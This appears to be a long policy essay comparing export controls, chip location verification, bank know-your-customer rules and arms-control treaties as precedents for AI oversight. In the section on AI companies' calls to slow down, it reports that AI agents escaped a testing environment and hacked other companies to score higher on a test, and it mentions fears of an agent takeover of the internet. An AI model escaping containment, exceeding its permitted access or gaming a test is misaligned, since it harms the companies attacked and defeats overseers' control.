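- In October 2026 a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in a scheme that prosecutors say involved about \$2.5 billion of AI technology, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).
- Federal agents arrested the owner of a California company over servers worth more than \$300 million, as Law360 reported in *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.
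- An Indian pharmaceutical company served as the route to Russia for chips worth \$300 million, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Much of this resembles the Khan network, which used middlemen and false destinations. Chips may be even harder to follow, because a chip can pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Most chips are also made outside the United States, where American police have little power.

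Chips can also reach companies with Chinese ties through licensed sales. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of almost twice as many chips to these companies as smugglers are thought to have moved in two years. The two figures cover different chips, and many of the approved sales never happened, but how strict a licensing system can be still depends on the government running it.

### Chips that report their location

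BIS has no reliable way to tell where a chip goes after its first export. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking routine.

The most discussed method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than

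$$d_{\max} = \frac{200 \times t}{2} \text{ km}$$

where $t$ is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from a different machine. It also can't separate places that are close together, such as Shenzhen and Hong Kong.

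IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that software-based location verification would be feasible and relatively cheap. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software. Only physical inspections and timed signals were accurate, secure, repeatable and possible to verify. In the more than 10 million scenarios they then simulated, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. They still recommend inspections as a follow-up, because the signals have serious limitations.

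In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that they could do the tracking. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can track chips for US government audits. Infeasibility is therefore no longer a strong objection, at least for cooperative customers.

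A better objection, made in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a Chinese intermediary, and its location won't show which. Another is that the bill may be too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits instead of signals. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the chips back first, which is why nuclear and chemical inspectors give so little notice.

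The privacy objection is mainly about security. Many AI chips have a sealed area that protects a customer's data even from the company running the data centre. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that using this area to answer location signals would give hackers a new way in, and that the 39 to 500 servers needed to send the signals would also be targets. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, replies that the method protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance.

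The Center for AI Safety is right about the signal itself, which shows roughly where a data-centre chip is but not what it is computing. That is much less than a mobile phone shows about its owner. R Street's concern is about the system behind the signal, which a promise about the signal's contents doesn't address. A government could also demand more later, such as a chip that reports its workload or shuts itself down. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected capabilities of this kind. The 2023 rules already required exporters to notify BIS about a few high-end gaming chips. If the performance limits stay fixed while consumer hardware improves, location checks could eventually reach computers in people's homes.

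### Could the government control published weights?

The Diffusion Rule covered closed models but not models with published weights. If a future government tried to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model, the developer could cite Bernstein.

The 1999 opinion is a limited precedent for model weights. It is not binding, and it relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a trillion weights that way, so a court might see them as closer to a machine than an essay. A developer could reply that researchers learn much from studying published weights. But the panel objected partly because licensing officials had unlimited discretion and no deadlines, and courts could not review their decisions. Congress could avoid those faults in a new law, though it would have to change the usual practice, since export licensing is still mostly exempt from court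 review.

A ban on publishing model weights would be easier to enforce before publication than the encryption controls were, because only a few developers can train a leading model, whereas one student could write Snuffle. Online commerce also needed everyone to have strong encryption, but it doesn't depend on wide access to the weights of the most dangerous models. However, no licence can recall weights or code after publication. Foreign competition did much to end the encryption controls, and Chinese companies already publish capable models that American law can't restrict. A licensing rule for weights could probably survive in court if Congress wrote it narrowly, but it would be useful only until a developer abroad published an equally dangerous model.

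## How know-your-customer rules make banks watch their customers

Money launderers are hidden among hundreds of millions of ordinary account holders, and no government agency has enough inspectors to find them, so most countries require banks to watch their customers. Of the four regimes, know-your-customer rules intrude the most on private life. Some researchers and companies want similar rules for firms that rent out compute.

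### From a cash deposit to a government database

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 limits how much banks can keep secret. It lets the Treasury demand records and reports that are highly useful in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations (Murphy, *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules*, Congressional Research Service, 2001).

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits \$6,000 in cash in the morning and \$5,000 in the afternoon. Since 1987 banks have had to add such transactions together, and this total is above \$10,000, so the bank must file a cash report even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) describes the steps. Software typically flags the total, and staff check the identity of the person at the counter. They record that person's name, address and taxpayer number, collect similar details about anyone the person is acting for, and send it all to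 FinCEN's database. Deliberately splitting the money over two days to avoid the report would be a crime called structuring, even if the owner earned it legally.

Since April 1996, banks have had to file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of \$5,000 or more if they suspect that the money is illegal or that someone is trying to evade the reporting rules. They must also report one that is out of character for the customer if they can find no reasonable explanation. That last test is the most intrusive, because a bank can apply it only if it knows what each customer normally does. In practice, software compares payments with the customer's history, and employees investigate the alerts and write up what they find.

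The bank may not tell the customer about the report. In September 2026, FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) clarified what the bank can say. Staff may ask where money came from, discuss the dates and amounts of a payment, and tell a customer that they are closing an account over suspected fraud. This is allowed even if a sensible customer could guess that a report exists, as long as staff don't reveal it. The banking regulators argue that a warning could help suspects escape and endanger the people who file reports. But secrecy also prevents customers from correcting mistakes in a report, because they can't confirm that it exists.

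Identity checks became a general legal duty after the attacks of September 2001. A bank must now collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, and verify the customer's identity. Since 2018 it has also had to understand the purpose of the relationship, build a risk profile and keep monitoring the account.

Similar rules exist nearly everywhere because of the Financial Action Task Force, a body that the G7 countries set up in 1989. It publishes 40 recommendations, and its assessors periodically review how well each country applies them. The recommendations aren't a treaty, and the assessors don't inspect individual customers' accounts. The task force puts pressure on countries with weak controls by listing them publicly, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business with them.

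### Why bank customers have little protection

Unlike the owner of an American chemical plant, a bank customer can't insist on a judge's approval before the government sees these reports. This is largely because of two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers and civil-liberties groups challenged the Bank Secrecy Act. The court upheld the Act. According to Murphy, it found that the duties did not burden banks enough to deny them due process and involved no illegal search. But two of the six justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements could raise constitutional problems, because financial transactions reveal much about a person's activities and beliefs.

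In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents suspected a Georgia man of running an illegal whiskey distillery. They used defective subpoenas to get copies of his cheques and deposit slips from his banks, and nobody told him. The Supreme Court held that he could not object. It found that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the banks' records because he had given the banks the information voluntarily and taken the risk that they would pass it on. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, also applies to other companies, and in 1979 the court extended it to the phone numbers a person dials.

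Congress partly reversed the result in 1978. The Right to Financial Privacy Act requires federal agencies to follow set procedures, such as getting a subpoena or warrant, before they can see an individual's bank records, and it usually gives the customer notice and a chance to object. But it exempts information that other federal laws require banks to report, so banks still send cash reports and suspicious activity reports to the government without a judge's approval. The Cato Institute wants Congress to remove the law's exceptions.

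The Supreme Court has since narrowed the third-party doctrine. In 2018 it refused to apply the doctrine to a week of location records from a suspect's phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a bank robbery had obtained two hours of a man's phone locations from Google. Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The majority treated location data differently from bank records partly because location data is far more revealing. They also reasoned that people don't really choose to share it, because they can hardly take part in modern life without a phone.

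Both reasons cast doubt on *Miller*, because a card statement can show visits to a clinic, a church and a bar, and most adults would struggle without an account. Johnson (2024), writing for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, argues that *Miller* has become untenable because the move from cash to electronic payments lets banks see much more of their customers' lives. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* for other reasons, asked whether his colleagues meant to give the doctrine "a quiet burial."

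The Supreme Court has not yet overruled *Miller*, and the majority described bank records as a more limited kind of information. Overruling it might not end the reports, because *Miller* is about investigators obtaining records that a bank already holds, whereas *California Bankers* upheld the duty to report. A court could still decide that such a duty is a reasonable form of regulation.

### The proposal that 254,394 comments stopped

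The United States nearly adopted the identity and monitoring rules earlier. In 1998 the House of Representatives passed a bill ordering the Treasury to write know-your-customer regulations. Representative Ron Paul objected that they would be expensive and do little against drug trafficking, that banks might be sued over mistaken reports, and that employees or hackers could misuse the data. The bill never became law, but four banking regulators proposed their own rule that December.

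The rule would have required every bank to have a formal programme for identifying its customers, learning what transactions were normal for them and reporting unusual ones. Many banks already did some of this informally. The regulators thought a written requirement would help banks when customers questioned their right to ask for information. They also had in mind a recent scandal in which Citibank helped the brother of a former Mexican president move large sums to Switzerland.

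The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four regulators, received 254,394 comments on the proposed rule over three months, and the overwhelming majority strongly opposed it. Small banks complained about the cost, but most comments were about privacy, according to the regulators' joint announcement (OCC 1999). The regulators withdrew the proposal on 23 March 1999, fifteen days after comments closed.

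The withdrawal changed less than it seemed to. The 1996 rule still required banks to report transactions that were out of character for a customer, so they still had to know what each customer normally did. The regulators also stressed that their support for the Bank Secrecy Act had not weakened.

Public opposition only delayed the most important parts of the proposal. By 31 August 2001, when Murphy updated her account of the affair, members of Congress had introduced several new bills against international money laundering. They included special restrictions on suspect foreign banking centres, a ban on accounts for offshore shell banks, and closer checks on foreigners' private banking. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed on 26 October, after the September 11 attacks, contained versions of all three and also required identity checks on anyone opening an account. The duty to learn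 a customer's normal business, which had caused much of the anger in 1999, became an explicit federal requirement in 2018.

### Do the reports catch criminals?

In fiscal year 2025, banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in addition to the 21.5 million cash reports. FinCEN presents the reports as a critical source of leads and evidence. Much of its support for this claim comes from IRS-CI, the tax service's criminal investigators, who searched the data in 94% of their cases. In 88.6% of the investigations they opened, the main subject already appeared in at least one report.

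*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), written for the Cato Institute, interprets the same figures differently. Only 11.7% of IRS-CI's new investigations began with a report. Anthony argues that if most reports help only after investigators have noticed a crime, the government could ask a judge for a warrant at that point instead of collecting everyone's data in advance.

Anthony's headline number, 275, is too low. He estimated the 2025 total at 2,631 investigations by averaging earlier years, and 11.7% of that is 308. He appears to have reached 275 by counting only the cases that began with a suspicious activity report, which make up 89.3% of the 11.7%, according to IRS-CI's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). The rest came from cash reports and a similar form that other businesses file. The actual 2025 total was 2,792 investigations, according to IRS-CI's *Annual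 Report 2025*, dated March 2026, two months before Anthony's article.

| | Anthony's estimated total | IRS-CI's actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 2,631 | 2,792 |
| Began with any report (11.7%) | 308 | 327 |
| Began with a suspicious activity report | 275 | 292 |
| Began with a bank's cash report | 28 | 30 |

The corrected figure is about 19% higher than Anthony's, but 327 investigations is still very few for more than 28 million reports. A more serious problem is that Anthony's figure and the corrected one both cover only one agency. The FBI, drug investigators and local police also use the data, and nobody has published how many of their cases began with a report. FinCEN counts 5,957 people arrested by the FBI in fiscal 2025 who were "tied to" reports, but "tied to" could mean that a report exposed them or only that an agent looked up their address.

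The 94% figure has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how often tax investigators found something they needed in the database. They nearly always check it, as one would expect when a search is quick and requires no warrant. Even the 88.6% is hard to interpret, since people who run cash businesses are more likely both to commit tax fraud and to appear in cash reports. By IRS-CI's own count, the data was the first signal in fewer than one case in eight, although the agency's head defended it as "often the first signal that something isn't right" in a press release by IRS-CI (2026).

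The government can't settle the dispute because it doesn't collect the evidence. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive data on the results of money-laundering investigations across agencies. A Justice Department task force was building a shared database that might have helped, but the department shut the task force down in 2025. About nine in ten users who answered FinCEN's survey in 2025 said the data was valuable. But response rates in earlier years were between 2% and 10%, and people who find the data useless may be less likely to respond. None of these figures measures deterrence, which could be the system's main benefit.

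The evidence is better on cash reports, most of which go unread. Between 2014 and 2023, banks and other businesses filed about 167 million of them, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal, according to GAO. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems. When GAO counted both routes for 2023 alone, agencies had opened less than 3% of the decade's reports. The study left out intelligence agencies. An unread report may become useful later, but someone could also steal or misuse it.

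Inflation has probably made this worse, since the \$10,000 threshold has never risen with it. The number of cash reports has grown by about 62% since 2002. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise the threshold. She said the Treasury might act, though its pending reform of bank compliance rules didn't include a change (Roland 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*).

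IRS-CI's figures suggest that a higher threshold would prevent few investigations. Only about 30 began with a bank's cash report in 2025. In at least two-thirds of the investigations that began solely with a cash report, the main subject's combined transactions were under \$20,000. Doubling the threshold to \$20,000 might therefore have prevented roughly 20 investigations, though some of those people might have appeared in other reports.

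Investigators can already use a more targeted method, sending banks requests about named suspects through FinCEN. In fiscal 2025, requests about 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 matches, an average of more than nine each. This supports Anthony's view that the government could rely more on searches for known suspects, though investigators still don't need a warrant for them. Removing identity checks would be harder than cutting cash reports, because a bank that doesn't know its customers can't answer these requests. Searches for known suspects would also miss anyone whom only a bank employee had noticed.

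The system also depends on banks taking their duties seriously. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 after its weak controls let criminals launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and it accounted for nearly all of the \$1.3 billion in penalties that FinCEN imposed in fiscal 2025. Penalties like that encourage other banks to report too much, because failing to file a report can ruin a bank, while filing an unnecessary one does it little harm.

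That extra reporting costs the government little because banks bear most of the expense. Anthony cites an estimate of \$59 billion a year for the industry, nearly 200 times FinCEN's budget. The estimate comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services and has an interest in a high figure, but even a tenth of it would be about 20 times what FinCEN spends.

### Closed accounts and hidden owners

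Banks can also protect themselves by closing customers' accounts. An account that triggers repeated alerts may cost more to investigate than it earns, and closing it is safer than explaining to a regulator why the bank kept it open. Charities that send money to war zones and businesses that handle migrants' remittances have complained about these closures for years. The customer may have broken no law, and no court reviews the suspicion before the bank closes the account.

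Another complaint was that regulators had encouraged banks to drop customers for political reasons. The Trump administration responded in August 2025 with an executive order calling for fair access to banking. In 2026, three regulators barred themselves from pressing banks to close accounts because of a customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer runs a lawful but politically unpopular business. These rules restrain officials, but a bank worried about money laundering can still close an account. The September statement on secrecy helps a little, since banks can no longer claim that the law forbids them to give any explanation.

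The government has also abandoned some monitoring. A 2021 law required many companies to tell FinCEN who really owns them, because criminals often hide behind companies that exist only on paper. Collection began in 2024 and drew several lawsuits. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies, about 99% of those the rule had covered, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026). Six law enforcement agencies had access to the data through a pilot programme, and three have since left the programme. FinCEN also withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying data on much smaller transfers across US borders, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

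So financial monitoring sometimes shrinks, but this cutback was oddly selective. An American shell company no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it, while a restaurant owner's cash deposits still go into a federal database.

### The same duty for cloud companies

A developer that doesn't own enough AI chips can rent them from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The cloud company's position is much like a bank's, because it knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. In 2023 Microsoft proposed know-your-customer duties for providers of powerful AI infrastructure. The same year, researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme limited to customers who rent very large amounts of compute. Providers would report high-risk cases to the government.

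The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024. Part of it came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. The part about AI came from an order President Biden signed in 2023.

| | US banks | 2024 draft for cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they identify | All account holders | Foreign customers |
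| What they collect | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Name, address, payment details, email, phone number, internet addresses used |
| What they report | Cash above \$10,000; suspicious activity | Foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks |
| Time to report | 15 days for cash, usually 30 for suspicious activity | 15 days |
| How long they keep identity records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or was last used |

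The two parts of the draft would have affected very different people. The 2023 order's initial threshold for an AI report was a training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations. On the chip described earlier, which achieves about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in practice, that takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

At an assumed rent of \$2 an hour, the run would cost around \$139 million. No student or small business would spend that much. But the identity checks had no minimum. They covered free trials and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so a foreign student who rented a small server for a blog would have had to identify herself. Cloud companies would also have had to work out which customers were foreign, probably by asking Americans for information too.

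The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back, which removed the main basis for the AI reports. The 2021 order remained, but the rule was still a draft in mid-2025. Export controls have since introduced some identity checks, such as those on remote users of the H200 chips sold to China.

The 2024 draft would have required customers to reveal more than their names, including the estimated size of a training run, its expected dates and the type of chip, but not the data or the finished weights. Even that information would be valuable to a competitor, because it shows when a rival might release a model and how much the rival is spending. Login records are more sensitive for individuals, since internet addresses can show roughly where a person was and when.

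American courts would probably treat these layers differently. In *Chatrie*, the majority compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. A developer's training data, code and weights resemble those documents, so the government would probably need a warrant to demand them. A bill for 29,000 chips looks more like the bank records in *Miller*. If that distinction holds, a reporting rule for compute could survive in court as long as it covered only accounts and quantities.

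Customers would also try the tricks that launderers use on banks. A developer could spread a training run over several cloud companies to stay below the threshold, as people do with cash deposits. This is harder with compute because the chips in a large run normally exchange data constantly over very fast connections, but researchers are developing training methods that need less communication. No single provider could detect the splitting, so somebody would have to combine the providers' records. A banned buyer could also rent through a shell company. To stop that, the provider would have to find out who owns the company, not just check the name on the account, and in 2025 FinCEN stopped requiring American companies to report their owners.

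A fixed compute threshold would cover more developers over time, just as the \$10,000 limit came to cover more cash transactions. If chip rents fell by 30% a year, the \$139 million run would cost about \$4 million after ten years, and many more companies and universities could afford one. Regulators might have good reason to keep watching runs of that size if they were still dangerous. But the Treasury never had to make that case for cash, because it left the limit unchanged while inflation increased the number of reports.

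## Why these regimes were accepted or refused

In March 1999 American regulators withdrew a know-your-customer rule after a public outcry, and in October 2001 Congress made identity checks compulsory. The checks had changed much less than the politics. Intrusive regimes have won political acceptance before, but that history helps with AI only if the causes of acceptance could recur. Four explanations are common: the watched party got something in return, rivals submitted to equal checks, the affected industry wanted the rules, or a disaster changed people's minds.

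### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the 1968 treaty, a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state and has no deadline for giving up its arsenal. Every other member promises never to build a bomb and accepts safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provides for exchanges of equipment and knowledge, and commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

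West Germany and Japan show how the bargain could work. Both had large nuclear industries and feared that inspectors would leak their secrets while American and British competitors escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. But both countries relied on American nuclear weapons for their defence, so access to technology was probably not the main reason they could do without their own.

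India also wanted nuclear technology, but it refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and Indian leaders would not accept permanent inferiority to a neighbour that had defeated them in a war in 1962. They later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group let India import reactors and fuel, much of what the treaty offered its members, even though India remained outside the treaty, kept its weapons and put only its civilian plants under safeguards.

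Countries still complain that the regime is discriminatory, which makes it hard to strengthen. Brazil has said since 2008 that it won't accept further restrictions until the nuclear-armed states make progress on disarmament. In 1996 India blocked a treaty banning nuclear tests, partly because it set no timetable for disarmament. India could do this alone because the negotiators worked by consensus, so Australia took the draft directly to the UN General Assembly, as Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recounts. Yet members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, and only North Korea has ever announced its withdrawal. Countries will accept an unequal bargain for decades if they benefit from it and powerful states support it.

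### Equality between rivals

In the summer of 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs, and no other country had any. That June Bernard Baruch, its delegate to a new UN commission, proposed what is probably the most intrusive control regime any government has put forward. An international authority would own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material, and would license and inspect all other nuclear work. The Security Council's permanent members would lose their veto over punishing violators.

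The Baruch Plan would have taken effect in stages. Inspectors would first have surveyed the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, and the United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Under the plan he would have had to expose and stop it while the Americans still had their bombs, and they would have kept the knowledge of how to make more. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and settle the controls later. The Americans found this no more attractive, because they would have had to disarm on trust.

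The commission approved Baruch's approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that let foreigners inspect his country, so the unequal terms may not have been decisive.

By 1987 each superpower had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, and each could learn roughly as much from inspections as the other. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to the on-site checks in the INF Treaty, including the permanent American post at Votkinsk. The United States had proposed letting inspectors visit any suspect site at short notice. When the Soviet side seemed ready to agree, US intelligence agencies and defence contractors realised that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors demand entry to their buildings,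 and Washington narrowed its proposal.

The INF Treaty fits the finding from the Uppsala database that symmetry between rivals goes with strong verification. But symmetry wasn't enough by itself. The superpowers were already close to parity in 1972, when they signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles, but that agreement relied entirely on satellites and other remote sensors because Soviet leaders still refused inspections. The Soviet Union accepted on-site checks only under a later leader who thought secrecy did more harm than good. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the wider history, concluding that technology sometimes limited what nuclear inspectors could verify, but the main obstacles were political.

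Panda also criticises writers on AI for not distinguishing IAEA safeguards from arms control, in which rival states check each other. A government can inspect its own AI companies without a rival's consent, but a deal between the United States and China would need both to agree.

### Chemical manufacturers in the Senate

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The treaty's opponents included four former defence secretaries and Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee. They argued that the most dangerous states would stay out or cheat, and that foreign inspectors would burden American businesses and steal their secrets.

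The second argument was hard to defend because the largest affected businesses disagreed with it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association had advised the negotiators for more than a decade, helped design the protections for confidential information and taken part in trial inspections. An association of smaller, specialised chemical makers also supported ratification.

Manufacturers had good commercial reasons to want the treaty. From April 2000, member countries had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, and needed assurances about end use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies \$600 million a year in exports. The industry also wanted to distance itself from poison gas after Western companies had supplied Iraq's weapons programme. The convention banned products that manufacturers didn't sell,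 so their main burdens were paperwork and an occasional inspection.

Industry support alone did not secure Senate approval. Manufacturers already backed the treaty in September 1996, when the administration pulled it from the Senate's schedule after Bob Dole, then the Republican candidate for president, came out against it. Dole changed his mind the day before the 1997 vote, after the White House agreed to a long list of conditions. Trade penalties have also had limited effect. Egypt and North Korea never joined the convention, and Israel signed but never ratified it, because their reasons for staying out concern security rather than chemical exports.

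A regime can also survive opposition from the businesses it affects. Bankers challenged the Bank Secrecy Act in the Supreme Court and lost, and the reporting system kept growing. Drug companies had more success against the biological protocol in 2001. Unlike the bankers, they were allied with the American government, which disliked the protocol for its own reasons.

### Disasters and ready-made plans

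Each of the regimes described so far arose partly in response to a shock. India's 1974 nuclear test led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Iraq's hidden programme to the Additional Protocol, and the September 11 attacks to compulsory identity checks at banks. The attacks helped advance proposals that members of Congress had already drafted.

A shock gives governments a reason to act quickly, but they still choose the response that suits them. In autumn 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The United States had rejected the protocol on biological weapons inspections that July, and the attacks did not revive it. In December the American delegation tried to end the negotiating group's mandate altogether. Congress tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous germs inside the United States. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also failed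 to persuade the superpowers to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946.

### The companies' calls to slow down

AI had its own, much smaller shock in July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the company had paused its model training.

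A week later, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported. The number of signatures later passed 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. SmarterX quotes the request, a single sentence asking the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Despite its title, the letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

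Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies had to slow down enough for safety work to keep pace. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
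3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei modeled the first step on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. This precedent differs from know-your-customer rules because a supervisor watches the bank, not its customers. Anthropic committed to the step without waiting for others and promised that evaluators could publish key findings without its editorial control. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Altman and Elon Musk expressed support within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction.

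The government responded with a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

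On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would also set a speed limit on using AI to build more AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that under this limit a new model could not help develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, and that the government could block risky training or releases. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

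Other company heads made related appeals that week. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there was reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation." But VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

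The July breach therefore changed minds inside the companies more than in Congress. One reason may be that it did so little damage. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic cost was minimal, but he fears that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The letter also called for tools that didn't yet exist, whereas Congress had draft laws ready in 2001. If a worse incident follows, lawmakers will at least have Amodei's outline, and they might pass it quickly, including any parts that nobody has thought through.

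### A worried public and a reluctant government

Most Americans share the companies' unease. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. Two-thirds disapproved of his handling of AI.

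These answers suggest that a limit on AI companies would be popular, but they are weak evidence of how people would react to the monitoring needed to enforce it. Americans in the 1990s presumably disliked money laundering, but they still sent regulators a quarter of a million comments when a proposal affected their own accounts. A limit enforced in data centres is more likely to keep public support than one that requires ordinary customers to identify themselves.

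Lawmakers and White House officials also increasingly regard AI company heads as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

### What China has said about checks

China publicly supports common rules but has said nothing specific about verifying them. In September its foreign ministry said American warnings about rapid AI development would only disrupt global governance efforts, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of a Guardian report. The research firm Omdia thought Beijing saw the warnings as an attempt to secure an American advantage.

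Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards." Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) does not mention inspections or other ways to check compliance. In November, when the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, a ministry spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groups, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

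China's government does not appear to have taken a public position on mutual verification, though some Chinese scholars are working on it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two countries could turn AI commitments into claims that each side can check. It describes methods at different stages of maturity and says that practical arrangements will need more research and testing. The paper shows that experts from both countries can discuss the subject, which is useful but commits neither government.

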